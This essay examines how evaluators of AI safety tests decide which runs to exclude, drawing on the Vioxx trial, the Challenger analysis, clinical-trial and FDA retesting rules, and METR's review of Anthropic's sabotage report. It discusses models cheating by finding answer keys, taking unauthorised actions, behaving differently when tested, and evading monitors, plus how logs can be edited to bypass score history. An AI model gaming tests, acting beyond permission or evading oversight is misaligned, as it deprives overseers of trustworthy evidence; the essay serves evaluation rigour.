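| Patients | Heart attacks without the three events (rofecoxib, naproxen) | Relative risk (95% interval) | Heart attacks with the three events (rofecoxib, naproxen) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
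|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17, 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 20, 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Aspirin recommended | 8, 0 | Infinite (from 1.65) | 8, 0 | Infinite (from 1.66) |
| Aspirin not recommended | 9, 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 12, 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

All three missing heart attacks were in patients for whom doctors would not have recommended aspirin. These patients made up most of the trial, and leaving out the heart attacks made the drug look safer for them. According to the editors, the omission led to the misleading conclusion that the risk differed between these patients and those for whom doctors would have recommended aspirin.

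Even without the three omitted events, patients on rofecoxib had over four times the heart attack risk of patients on naproxen, and the confidence interval excluded equal risk. But the article gave percentages instead of the numbers of heart attacks, and it presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen. That interpretation may have reassured readers more than the omission did.

Merck's defence was that the heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. This is a serious argument because such a date applies to favourable and unfavourable results alike. The longer follow-up also added patient time to both groups, so the rate on rofecoxib barely changed, from about 7.3 to 7.4 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years, while the rate on naproxen fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. Merck also told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that it had disclosed the events to the US Food and Drug Administration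 (FDA) in 2000.

But the article counted stomach and gut events for a month longer than it counted heart attacks, and didn't tell readers. Curfman and colleagues also cite an internal memorandum of 5 July 2000 as evidence that at least two authors knew of the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The authors revised the article twice after that date without adding them. The editors also found that somebody had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. A cut-off date can justify leaving late events out of a primary analysis, but it doesn't explain why the authors failed to mention them.

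The journal's editors were also slow to act. They learned of the three events in 2001, when the FDA published them, but assumed that the authors had found out too late to include them. James Wright told CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, that the editors should have acted then. Wright was not neutral, because law firms in the Vioxx litigation had hired him as an expert witness. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after finding that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke.

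### The flights missing from the Challenger analysis

Leaving out reassuring results can also hide a danger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, managers and engineers from NASA and its contractor Thiokol discussed whether cold weather made it unsafe to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They were worried about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights. The shuttle launched the next morning at about 31°F, and a joint failed, killing the crew.

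The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers had compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. Those flights had joint temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, with no obvious pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, damage was clearly more common at low temperatures, occurring on all four flights at 63°F or below but only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

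According to *Case study*, a set of course notes on the disaster, the engineers left out the undamaged flights because they thought these held no information about the effect of temperature, so the mistake did not require bad faith. Excluding all of the undamaged flights and none of the damaged ones makes the damage rate in the formula 100% at every temperature.

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 0.3% chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the commission drew the line between warm and cold flights after seeing the data. The commission also called damage below 65°F "almost a certainty", but four flights are weak support for that, since four out of four is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 47%. Even so, the full data gave a strong reason not to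 launch at a temperature 22 degrees below that of any earlier flight.

Evaluators who read only unsafe transcripts to find out what triggers misconduct may mistake a feature common to all transcripts for a trigger. If 60% of the unsafe transcripts mention a deadline, the deadline may be the trigger, but the safe transcripts may mention one just as often.

The commission also describes how a warning can disappear as it moves up an organisation. After the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, an 18-page briefing noted that low temperature had made gas leaks past the seals more likely. For the top-level review in February, the briefing was reduced to a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable, and the record of that review doesn't mention temperature. NASA's system also tracked only anomalies outside the range of previous experience. Each damaged flight widened that range, so similar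 damage on later flights fell within it.

### Evidence of selective reporting in AI

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected over 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. Of the results, grouped by model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

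These figures show that selective reporting would be hard to detect, but not that it happened. Two organisations can get different scores because they used different prompts or token limits. Some details may also exist in documents that the collection doesn't cover. The audit can't count evaluations that a developer ran and never published, which matter most for this question.

Anthropic's grading errors on Cybench clearly made models look safer, but they were scoring errors, not exclusions. The consumer-agents study had a one-sided exclusion rule, but its published results show that the effect was small.

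In other cases there is reason to suspect bias but no way to measure it. For example, the consumer-agents study left some runs unmeasured because its graders disagreed, and xAI left out multi-agent results for Grok 4.20. The missing results could be better or worse than the published ones.

None of these cases shows a developer removing valid evidence of danger to lower a published rate, but outsiders would struggle to find such a case if it existed. In the VIGOR trial, outsiders learned of the memorandum showing what the authors knew only because lawyers obtained it by subpoena, five years after publication.

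### The cost of keeping invalid results

Keeping every alarm to avoid these biases can hide real alarms among invalid ones. Suppose a grader flags 200 of 10,000 runs as unsafe and 190 of these are false alarms. The reported rate is 2%, while the true rate is 0.1%. If the next version of the model misbehaves twice as often, the number of flagged runs rises only from 200 to 210. Two such counts would typically differ by about 20 through chance alone, so evaluators could not tell from them that the model had become less safe. Without the false alarms, the count would double from 10 to 20, and evaluators would at least look more closely.

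False alarms also take up reviewers' time. A reviewer who reads a random 20 of the 200 flagged transcripts would find one real case on average, and none about a third of the time. If most alarms are false, reviewers may start dismissing them without reading carefully.

Keeping invalid runs can also make a model look safer. Suppose a server fault crashes 300 of 1,000 runs before the model has any opportunity to misbehave, and 20 of the other 700 are unsafe. The unsafe rate is 2.0% if the evaluators count the crashed runs as safe and 2.9% if they exclude them. The second figure is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves when it has the opportunity.

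## Who decides on exclusions, and by what rules

Evaluators need a procedure that treats safe and unsafe runs alike, so that they neither discard real alarms nor keep false ones. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not specify who should decide whether to repeat a faulty run, or whether that person may see the scores.

### From a flag to a ruling

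A flag is a claim that something may be wrong with a run. Anyone who works with the results can be allowed to raise one, including the model's developer or an automated reviewer, because a flag does not by itself exclude a run. But if somebody finds a fault in one run, the evaluators should search every other run for the same fault, whatever results those runs produced.

Whoever excludes a run needs evidence that doesn't depend on the run's result, such as a failed server check or a version number that differs from the plan. They also need to explain how the fault could have changed the outcome. A remark that the model's behaviour seems out of character meets neither requirement.

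The person who rules on the flag should not benefit from the decision. Within a company, that means someone whose product launch doesn't depend on the result. When an outside organisation runs the evaluation, the developer operates the servers and may hold the only evidence of a fault. It can give the evaluators its server logs and leave the ruling to them. It should supply the logs for every run, not only those it disputes, so that the evaluators can check whether the same fault affected the favourable ones.

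Ideally, the person who decides whether to exclude a result doesn't know the score. This is easy when the alleged fault is in the setup, because a colleague can prepare a file with the server status, response times and error codes but without the model's answers. If the alleged fault is a simulated user's mistake, the reviewer has to read the transcript, but evaluators can cut it off just after the mistake so that the reviewer judges the mistake before learning what the model did next.

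Evaluators can also include unflagged runs in the review. Suppose a reviewer receives 40 flagged and 40 unflagged runs without knowing which are which, and calls 30 of the flagged runs and 10 of the unflagged ones invalid. Either the flagging process missed many faults or the reviewer finds faults too readily, and the evaluators should find out which before they exclude any results.

Some cases will remain borderline. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs were scored unsafe and reviewers can't agree on 12 of the runs, of which seven were scored unsafe and five safe. Keeping the original scores gives an unsafe rate of 2.0%, excluding all 12 gives 1.3%, and counting all 12 as unsafe gives 2.5%. A reasonable default is to keep the original scores in the primary analysis and publish the 2.5% beside it, so that nobody can lower the rate by starting a dispute.

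### Rules written before the results

Researchers in many fields preregister their studies, agreeing on their approach and objectives before collecting data. The International Network calls this best practice for AI evaluations too. Under its definition, evaluators document, review and approve both the experiments and draft reports of the results before they start setting up access to the model.

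Drafting the report that early forces evaluators to decide what they will disclose. They can prepare a table with blank cells for the number of runs planned, the number excluded for each reason, and the number of excluded runs that were unsafe.

Each exclusion rule should specify the event, the record that proves it, how to treat the run, and the maximum number of repeats. For example, a rule could read, "If the target server fails its automatic check before the model's first action, repeat the run once and keep both logs." If the rule is only "exclude technical failures", someone must decide what counts as a technical failure after the results are in.

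A rule written in advance can still be unfair. A developer could preregister a rule that removes every run with a tool error, knowing that its model tends to misbehave when tools fail. Evaluators can check for this by applying the proposed rule to an earlier model's results and comparing the shares of safe and unsafe runs it would remove. A large difference is a reason to re-examine the rule, although the new model may behave differently.

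The plan should also fix the number of runs for the primary analysis, partly to prevent evaluators from stopping when the results look good. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is 3%. If the evaluators check the results after 100 runs, they have about a 19% chance of seeing a rate of 1% or less, and could stop there. If they commit to 1,000 runs, the chance of finishing with a rate that low is about 2 in 100,000.

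An evaluation can fix either the number of runs launched, as Chen and colleagues recommend, or the number of valid runs completed. Fixing the number launched is harder to manipulate, but in a propensity evaluation it can mean that crashed runs count as safe. Fixing the number of valid runs and replacing crashed runs avoids this problem, but only if the replacement rule doesn't depend on what the model did.

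Neither approach deals with faults that nobody foresaw. According to Dubois and colleagues, researchers discovered such a fault in AgentHarm, the set of explicitly malicious tasks, only after its release. Error messages could show the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", and evaluators who had missed this leak could not have written a rule for it in advance.

Small trial runs catch some of these faults. The International Network recommends alternating between small debugging runs and larger validation runs, and starting the full evaluation only once the setup works. If a fault appears later, evaluators can write a dated amendment, preferably drafted by somebody who hasn't seen the outcomes, and apply it to all runs, including those already finished. In the AgentHarm case, they could search every transcript for the file path. The original analysis should remain the primary one,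 with the amended figures beside it. If the fault makes the original analysis meaningless, it is better to do new runs than to correct the total.

None of this is compulsory. The guidance builds on AI 800-2, NIST's initial draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, which was released for comment in January 2026. The International Network's guidance also does not cover propensity evaluations and leaves much of the detail on agents to other documents, although disputes about exclusion are likely to be hardest when they involve misconduct by agents.

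### How clinical trials handle interrupted treatment

Clinical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because some patients stop taking drugs, switch treatments or turn out to be ineligible. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, addressed this in guideline E9, *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). Under its intention-to-treat principle, researchers analyse patients according to the treatment they were assigned, even if they did not follow it. Patients with severe side effects are more likely to stop, so an analysis of only those who finished would make a drug look more tolerable than it is.

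E9 allows a few exclusions, including patients who failed an entry criterion. Dropping these patients doesn't introduce bias if researchers measured the criterion before assigning the treatment, can detect violations objectively, examine every patient equally closely, and drop everyone they find in violation. An evaluation run whose server failed its check before the model's first action can meet all four conditions. A run that reviewers examined only because the model misbehaved fails the condition on equal scrutiny.

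An addendum, E9(R1) (2019), asks researchers to define exactly what they want to estimate before choosing a method. They must say in advance how they will treat intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what the results mean. The addendum describes five strategies, which the table applies to a patient who stops taking a drug and, by analogy, to a model that finds the answer key during a run.

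| Strategy | Patient who stops the drug | Model that finds the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the later results anyway | Keep the recorded success |
| Composite | Count stopping as a treatment failure | Count the run as a failure |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the result if the patient had continued | Estimate the result if the key had been hidden |
| While on treatment | Use results up to the point of stopping | Score the progress made before finding the key |
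| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have stopped | Study only tasks on which the model would not use a key |

METR's highest and lowest time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to the treatment-policy and composite strategies. METR calculated its middle figure by discarding the runs with cheating. Discarding is a method of calculation, not one of the five strategies, and it could serve either the hypothetical or the principal-stratum strategy, depending on the assumptions. Evaluators who say only that they discarded the runs therefore leave unclear what their figure is meant to estimate.

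The intention-to-treat principle applies only partly to safety evaluations. Its main purpose is to preserve a fair comparison between randomly assigned groups, and many of these evaluations report a rate for one model without a comparison group. Keeping every run also isn't always cautious. E9 warns that including all patients is generally not conservative in trials meant to show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, because patients who didn't follow their treatment can make the two treatments look more alike. Similarly, counting crashed runs as safe can hide a difference between two models. Evaluators can also restart a run from the same point, which clinicians can't do with a patient.

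### How drug manufacturers handle a failed test

The rules for testing manufactured drugs deal more directly with unwelcome results. The FDA's guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2006, revised 2022) applies when a laboratory result falls outside the required limits, for example because tablets contain too little of the active ingredient. The laboratory first looks for an assignable cause, meaning a documented error such as a wrong dilution or a faulty instrument. If it finds one, it can invalidate the result and repeat the test. If it doesn't, the failed result stands and the manufacturer must widen the investigation to production.

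The manufacturer may retest the original sample as part of that investigation, preferably using a different analyst. It must set the maximum number of retests in advance and can't change that number in response to the results. The guidance doesn't allow a statistical outlier test to invalidate a chemical result, because such a test can't identify the cause of an extreme value. The guidance also tells analysts to stop a test if they notice an obvious error, instead of finishing it to see the result.

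These restrictions follow *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), in which a federal court in New Jersey held that a manufacturer must investigate failing results and can't keep retesting a batch until it passes and then disregard the failure. Regulators call such retesting "testing into compliance."

The requirement for an assignable cause suits AI evaluations well and has much the same effect as the setup-or-model test. The rule about stopping also applies. If engineers notice at noon that a host is serving a degraded model, they should pause the evaluation. Otherwise, they could wait to see the afternoon's results and invalidate them only if they look bad. The FDA also expects laboratory errors to be rare and treats frequent errors as a sign of a deeper problem. An evaluation team that invalidates a fifth of its runs should likewise question the whole setup.

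Retests mean much less for a language model than for a drug. A well-mixed sample contains one true amount of the ingredient, so several careful retests can cast doubt on the first result. In an example from the FDA's guidance, the first test finds 89.5% of the stated amount, below the 90% minimum, and seven retests all give about 99%. Even if the laboratory finds no error, the manufacturer's quality unit might conclude after a thorough investigation that the first result did not reflect the batch.

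A model can behave differently from run to run without any error in the measurement. If its true unsafe rate is 2%, an unsafe run will be followed by seven safe ones about 87% of the time. At 10%, this will still happen almost half the time. Seven safe reruns therefore don't show that the original unsafe run was a mistake.

The FDA's procedure also begins only when a test fails, so a laboratory error that lets a bad batch pass may go unnoticed. This gap does less harm than investigating only unsafe runs in an AI evaluation, because the manufacturer can't drop a failure without finding a cause. But evaluators who copied the procedure would still need to look for faults in safe runs.

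### Errors by automated reviewers

A large evaluation produces more transcripts than people can read, so NIST searched for cheating by giving language models a rubric that listed the known risks for each benchmark. Dubois and colleagues suggest that rubrics can also include an "other" category to help reveal unexpected problems.

An automated reviewer's errors bias the result if they are more common in unsafe runs than in safe ones. Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 runs, of which 200 are unsafe, and 5% of both safe and unsafe runs are faulty. The reviewer finds 90% of the faults in each group, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the valid safe runs and 30% of the valid unsafe runs, perhaps because misconduct looks like a malfunction.

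| | Unsafe runs | Safe runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Faulty | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Flagged | 66 | 534 | 600 |
| Flagged and faulty | 9 | 441 | 450 |
| Share of flags that are correct (precision) | 14% | 83% | 75% |
| Share of faults found (recall) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The reviewer judges 98% of all runs correctly. But if the evaluators exclude every run it flags, 134 unsafe and 9,266 safe runs remain, and the reported unsafe rate falls from 2.0% to 1.4%. The figures for all runs don't show this problem, because safe runs greatly outnumber unsafe ones.

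Several known weaknesses of automated reviewers could cause such a gap. According to Dubois and colleagues, some refuse to analyse a transcript, and a refusal seems most likely when the content is harmful. Reviewers also sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, which matters if a developer uses one of its models to check another. Reviewers often struggle with long transcripts, so they may miss more faults in them.

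Evaluators measure these errors by comparing the reviewer's verdicts with human labels. A random sample of 400 runs from this example would contain only about eight unsafe runs, and the reviewer would wrongly flag two or three of them, which is too few to estimate its error rate reliably. Dubois and colleagues recommend stratified sampling, which takes a set number of runs from each category. If the evaluators labelled 100 unsafe and 100 safe runs, including runs the reviewer had not flagged, they would expect about 28 false flags among the unsafe runs and one among the safe runs.

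One careful person can label a simple fact, such as whether a tool returned an error. It takes judgement to decide whether a simulated user's mistake could have changed the outcome, so several people should label the same runs. Evaluators can then report how often the labellers agreed, since a reviewing model can't be expected to match a standard that people themselves disagree on.

Dubois and colleagues labelled about a quarter of their transcripts to validate their refusal classifier. After reviewing the results, they widened the definition of indirect refusal and compared the new version with the same labels. This is a sensible way to improve a classifier, but agreement with labels that helped shape it can overstate how well it will do on new transcripts. For exclusions, evaluators should set some labelled runs aside until they have finished the rubric. They also need to validate the reviewer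 again if they change the model behind it, as Dubois and colleagues advise.

Even a validated reviewer is better used to flag runs than to decide which ones to exclude. In the 10,000-run example, people would have to read the 600 flagged transcripts. If they excluded only the 450 faulty ones, the unsafe rate would return to 2.0%. The 50 faults that the reviewer missed would not bias the rate, because the reviewer missed the same share of faults in both groups.

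### A record of every change

Whoever rules on an exclusion should leave enough information for someone else to reverse it. Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations, records much of this information. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that when an evaluator changes a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value and every later one, along with the author and reason for each change. Inspect also adds the edit to the run's list of events and, by default, recalculates the overall results.

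Inspect has a separate function for marking runs as invalid. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the function stores the time and author of the decision, but giving a reason is optional. It also marks the whole log as containing invalid runs. If the log belongs to a set of evaluations, Inspect automatically retries it the next time somebody runs the set. An evaluator who invalidates an unsafe run can therefore get a new attempt without separately deciding to rerun it, so the limit on reruns has to apply from the moment of invalidation. The function that reverses an invalidation doesn't take an author or a reason.

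These features help honest teams keep track of their decisions, but they don't prevent tampering. UK AISI also describes how users can read a log, change it directly and write it back to the same location, which bypasses the score history. Evaluators can guard against this by storing a copy, as soon as the evaluation ends, where the team can't alter it. They can also give an outsider a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file.

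Inspect's logs record other details that help with disputes: the planned and completed numbers of runs, changes to settings such as time limits during the evaluation, and the version of the code, including whether it had uncommitted changes. If the evaluators keep their exclusion rules in the same repository as the code, the log also shows which version of the rules existed when the evaluation began.

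Inspect doesn't require the person who rules on an exclusion to link to the evidence, name the rule they applied, or say whether they had seen the score. The invalidation record has a field for additional information, so a team can require its members to enter all three there.

### Are fixed rules too rigid?

Agent evaluations change much faster than drug tests. New models find shortcuts that earlier ones missed, and developers replace tools and hosts between releases. Evaluators may also have little time, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. Exclusion rules from the previous model may be out of date, and following them strictly could produce a headline figure that everyone involved knows is wrong.

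This is a good argument against relying on a complete list of faults, but a weaker one against fixing the procedure in advance. Evaluators can't always predict which shortcut the next model will find, but they can still settle who decides on exclusions, what evidence that person needs, how many runs to launch and how to handle amendments. They can do most of this work before they receive the model and reuse it for the next one. After fixing the primary analysis, they can still run others, as long as they label them as later additions.

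Limited resources are a harder problem, especially for small organisations. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators may face this problem and leaves open which practices they should prioritise. A team of three may have nobody left to make a blinded ruling. It can still write down and date its rules, launch a fixed number of runs and keep the original scores, all of which take little time or money. It could then ask another organisation to rule only on exclusions that would move the model across a red line.

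Some evaluations don't even need a fixed number of conversations. Experts who spend a week trying to provoke a new kind of misconduct change their approach after every conversation, so a fixed number would get in their way. They can work without one if they report what they found as examples and don't calculate a success rate.

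## Excluded results in the safety case and the public report

A ruling on an exclusion determines which runs count towards the reported rate. The developer still has to decide what the excluded runs mean for its safety case and how much to tell the public about them.

A safety case uses arguments to link claims to evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model rarely takes unauthorised actions and offer as evidence 1,000 test runs with a low rate of such actions. The argument is the reasoning for why those runs support the claim. Here, it depends on the test tasks resembling real work, the grader catching unauthorised actions, and the model behaving no better in tests than elsewhere. In a large safety case, narrow claims like this one support broader ones, up to the claim that the system is acceptably safe.

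A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. If the model deleted a customer's files without permission, that would cast doubt on the claim. If the grader missed violations that people had planted in the transcripts, that would cast doubt on the evidence. If the model could recognise the tests, all 1,000 results might be accurate, but the step from test behaviour to real behaviour would be doubtful.

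### Why the doubt remains after an exclusion

Excluding a result doesn't address the doubt it raised. If one batch has an unsafe rate of 10%, the developer has reason to doubt that unsafe behaviour is rare. Removing the batch leaves less evidence, none of which explains the 10%. The developer can address the doubt by finding a cause, repeating the test or making a weaker claim.

METR dealt with several such doubts when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used a language model to scan its training environments for incentives to seek power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. If those environments had been unusual, the scan could have missed the worst ones. Anthropic had people do a basic check that the unscanned environments looked no more worrying than the rest, which substantially reduced METR's uncertainty.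 The check was less thorough than repeating the scan, but it directly addressed the missing results.

Anthropic also withheld the score from a test of whether the model could misbehave so rarely that the misconduct would never appear in testing but would appear in a large deployment. It found that the test had not drawn out the model's full ability and said it had no confidence in the value of the results. METR first objected that Anthropic should report the score anyway, then dropped the objection after learning that the score was low. A low score would have looked reassuring, so Anthropic gained nothing by withholding it. But the safety case still lacked a good measurement of this ability.

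A fault in one evaluation can also be a reason to doubt others. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A developer that excludes a batch because of a broken grader should therefore check where else it used that grader.

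### One discrepant batch with three endings

The four batches of 250 runs, with 5, 6, 4 and 25 unsafe outcomes, show how the answer to a doubt affects the claim. Suppose an unsafe outcome is an unauthorised action, and the developer defines "rarely" as an observed rate of at most 3%. In the first three batches the model edited code in a repository, and in the fourth it managed a cloud account, where it could shut down servers.

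**The evaluators find the cause and repeat the test.** They discover a configuration file in the cloud account with a message that the model's supervisor had approved all changes. The file was in all 250 runs of the fourth batch and none of the other 750. It could explain the high rate, because the grader counted actions as unauthorised even though the model had been told they were approved. The evaluators delete the file, repeat the whole batch and find six unsafe outcomes. If the true rate in the cloud account were still 10%, the chance of six or fewer would be about 3 in a million. The new total is 21 unsafe outcomes in 1,000 runs, or 2.1%, so the developer can make its claim for both kinds of work.

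The excluded runs are still relevant to a different claim because they suggest that the model acts more freely when it reads in a file that it has approval. An attacker who could edit the file could forge that approval, so the safety case needs evidence that the model, or the software around it, checks where an approval comes from.

**The evaluators find the cause but can't repeat the test.** Suppose the cloud account belonged to an outside partner that has since closed it. The evaluators can show that the 25 unsafe outcomes are unreliable, but they have no valid results for work in cloud accounts. The remaining 15 unsafe outcomes in 750 runs, or 2.0%, therefore support a claim about repositories but not the broader claim that includes cloud accounts. The developer could deny the model access to cloud accounts until it has a new test, or require a person to approve each change.

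**The evaluators find no cause.** All 1,000 runs stay in the total, the rate is 4.0%, and the developer can't claim that unauthorised actions are rare. It can't safely limit the claim to repositories either, because the fourth batch may have differed from the others in ways nobody recorded, and the unknown cause could also affect work in repositories.

The developer can still make a claim that would hold even if the high rate is typical. The 95% interval for the fourth batch alone is about 7% to 14%. At the upper end, the model attempts an unauthorised action in 14% of tasks. If a monitor blocks 95% of these actions, one gets through in about 0.7% of tasks. The developer could base its safety case on that figure, but only after testing the monitor on actions like those in the fourth batch.

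### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Critics of safety cases, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined its safety case. The same kind of assumption can bias decisions about which evaluation results to exclude, because someone who already believes that a model is safe will more readily accept a technical fault as the explanation for an alarming batch of results than for a reassuring one.

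METR's review points to a related weakness in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic never specified, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without such a limit, Anthropic can treat each new incident as a minor exception.

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers are prone to the same bias without one, and that a written argument at least gives others something specific to attack. They recommend deliberately searching for defeaters, ideally with a reviewer assigned to find them. Anthropic had an internal team review its report, and METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two of its significant objections and six minor ones.

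This reply is convincing only if reviewers can see the omitted evidence. METR learned of the failed scans and the problems with SHADE-Arena through private correspondence, so someone who had only the report could not have raised either point. A developer can make the search for defeaters more credible by giving reviewers the excluded results first and keeping every unanswered doubt in the published case.

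### What the public report should show

A public report needs enough information for readers to reconstruct the total and see how the exclusions changed the rate. The table gives this information for the case where the evaluators found the configuration file and repeated the batch. It adds 12 runs from the first three batches that crashed before the model acted, and one evaluation that the developer ran but left out of its safety profile. The dates and details are invented.

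| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs planned | 1,000 |
| Runs launched, including reruns | 1,262, with 46 unsafe outcomes |
| Excluded because the server failed before the model's first action | 12, with no unsafe outcomes; all rerun |
| Excluded because a file falsely stated that changes were approved | 250, with 25 unsafe outcomes; all rerun |
| Runs analysed | 1,000, with 21 unsafe outcomes |
| Unsafe rate with the repeated fourth batch | 2.1% |
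| Unsafe rate with the original fourth batch | 4.0% |
| Rule for server failures | Written on 2 March, before the first run |
| Ruling on the false approval | Made on 19 March, after the results, by a reviewer from another team who saw the configuration files but not the scores |
| Evaluations run but not reported | One test of whether the model hides its mistakes: 200 runs, three flagged as unsafe, withheld because the grader missed known cases |

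The number of unsafe outcomes among the excluded runs is the most useful entry and takes almost no effort to publish. Without it, a reader would know that the evaluators excluded 262 runs but not that these included more than half of the 46 unsafe outcomes. The date of the ruling matters because the evaluators decided to exclude the batch only after seeing that it was discrepant. This timing gives readers a reason to look closely at the evidence for the ruling, though it doesn't make the ruling wrong.

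The last row is the hardest to verify, since readers can't detect an evaluation that the developer never mentions. Before running each evaluation, the developer could add it to a list held by an outside body. Readers could then compare the list with the report.

### What existing standards ask for

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI sets the broadest duty to report results. Developers of the most advanced models can sign the code as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks, and explain how they ran and scored the tests. This should cover a whole evaluation that went badly. But under this wording, a developer could decide that a batch of results it considers invalid is also irrelevant.

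Signatories must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing the model would no longer hold, in effect listing some defeaters in advance. They must update their report if later developments materially undermine the justification, and include a log of what changed and why. They must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after release, and keep track of key decisions in the risk assessment, which would include a ruling on a discrepant batch if the safety case depended on it. Most of this information goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish only a summary with high-level descriptions, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

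STREAM is a standard for publicly reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria cover the number of test items and runs, the uncertainty of the results, and notable disagreements about how to interpret them. Developers should also state what result would have disproved their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. No criterion covers the number of excluded runs, so a developer could satisfy the standard while reporting only how many runs it kept.

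Reed and colleagues (2025) used STREAM to compare reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, they argue that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements to the tests. But STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a badly flawed evaluation can comply if it is clearly described.

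Evaluation Cards, the framework by Reuel and colleagues, includes items on logging runs, changes made during an evaluation, and differences between the runs and the analysis. However, its website fills in records from material that others have published, and the researchers leave process decisions, such as changes made partway through, to linked documents such as preregistrations. An unpublished exclusion therefore won't appear on the website. The published material is also sparse, since the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the website checks for.

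NIST AI 800-2, the US draft on automated benchmarks, devotes one of its three sections to analysing and reporting results. The International Network asks evaluators who refine a protocol as they go to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. This guidance covers protocol changes, such as new prompts or scoring rubrics, so evaluators would have to extend it to exclusions themselves. Doing so would produce much of the table above.

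### What developers disclose in practice

System cards from 2026 disclose some exclusions well and others poorly, sometimes in the same document. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gave results at every cut-off of its memorisation filter, which is more than any of these standards clearly requires, but it gave no score for MMMU-Pro. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 showed which three multi-agent results were missing, but gave a specific reason for only one of them.

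Different documents about the same model can give different impressions. Anthropic's conclusion about the research abilities of Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a staff survey. According to the sabotage report, none of the 16 participants believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The system card reports that three had originally said this was likely and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR wrote that the sabotage report somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have put pressure on the five.

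The five may have misunderstood the question. But following up only on unwelcome answers would be like rerunning only failed tests. Anthropic could have guarded against this by asking the other 11 the same follow-up questions. It could also have reported both the original and the revised answers in each document. Under STREAM, information counts only if it appears in the report being assessed, which prevents a developer from putting a simple figure in one document and the information that complicates it in another.

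For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the clearest account of an exclusion came from an outside evaluator, METR. It published the model's time horizon under all three treatments of cheating, so readers could see how much the choice of treatment changed the estimate.

These examples can't show which developer excludes the most results. More is known about Anthropic's exclusions partly because it publishes long system cards and allowed METR to question it about unpublished details. Critics would find fewer faults if a developer disclosed less.

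### Legitimate limits on disclosure

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. A transcript from a biology evaluation may contain instructions for making a pathogen. Publishing a secret test set would let later models train on the answers, and logs can reveal how a company builds its models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), therefore treats maximum transparency as the default but allows the scope of a report to be adjusted where appropriate.

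The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure. The public would see results on public benchmarks and each study's limitations, trusted networks would see detailed methods, and private datasets would stay private. For some items, including the main findings, the level can depend on the result. This makes sense if an alarming result would help an attacker, but the public could then learn least when the results are worst. Counts of excluded runs would rarely help an attacker, and it makes sense to list them among a study's limitations.

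If details are too dangerous to publish, STREAM allows a developer to give them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the public report. When results are excluded, the body could confirm in its statement that it had read the excluded transcripts and agreed with the reasons for excluding them.

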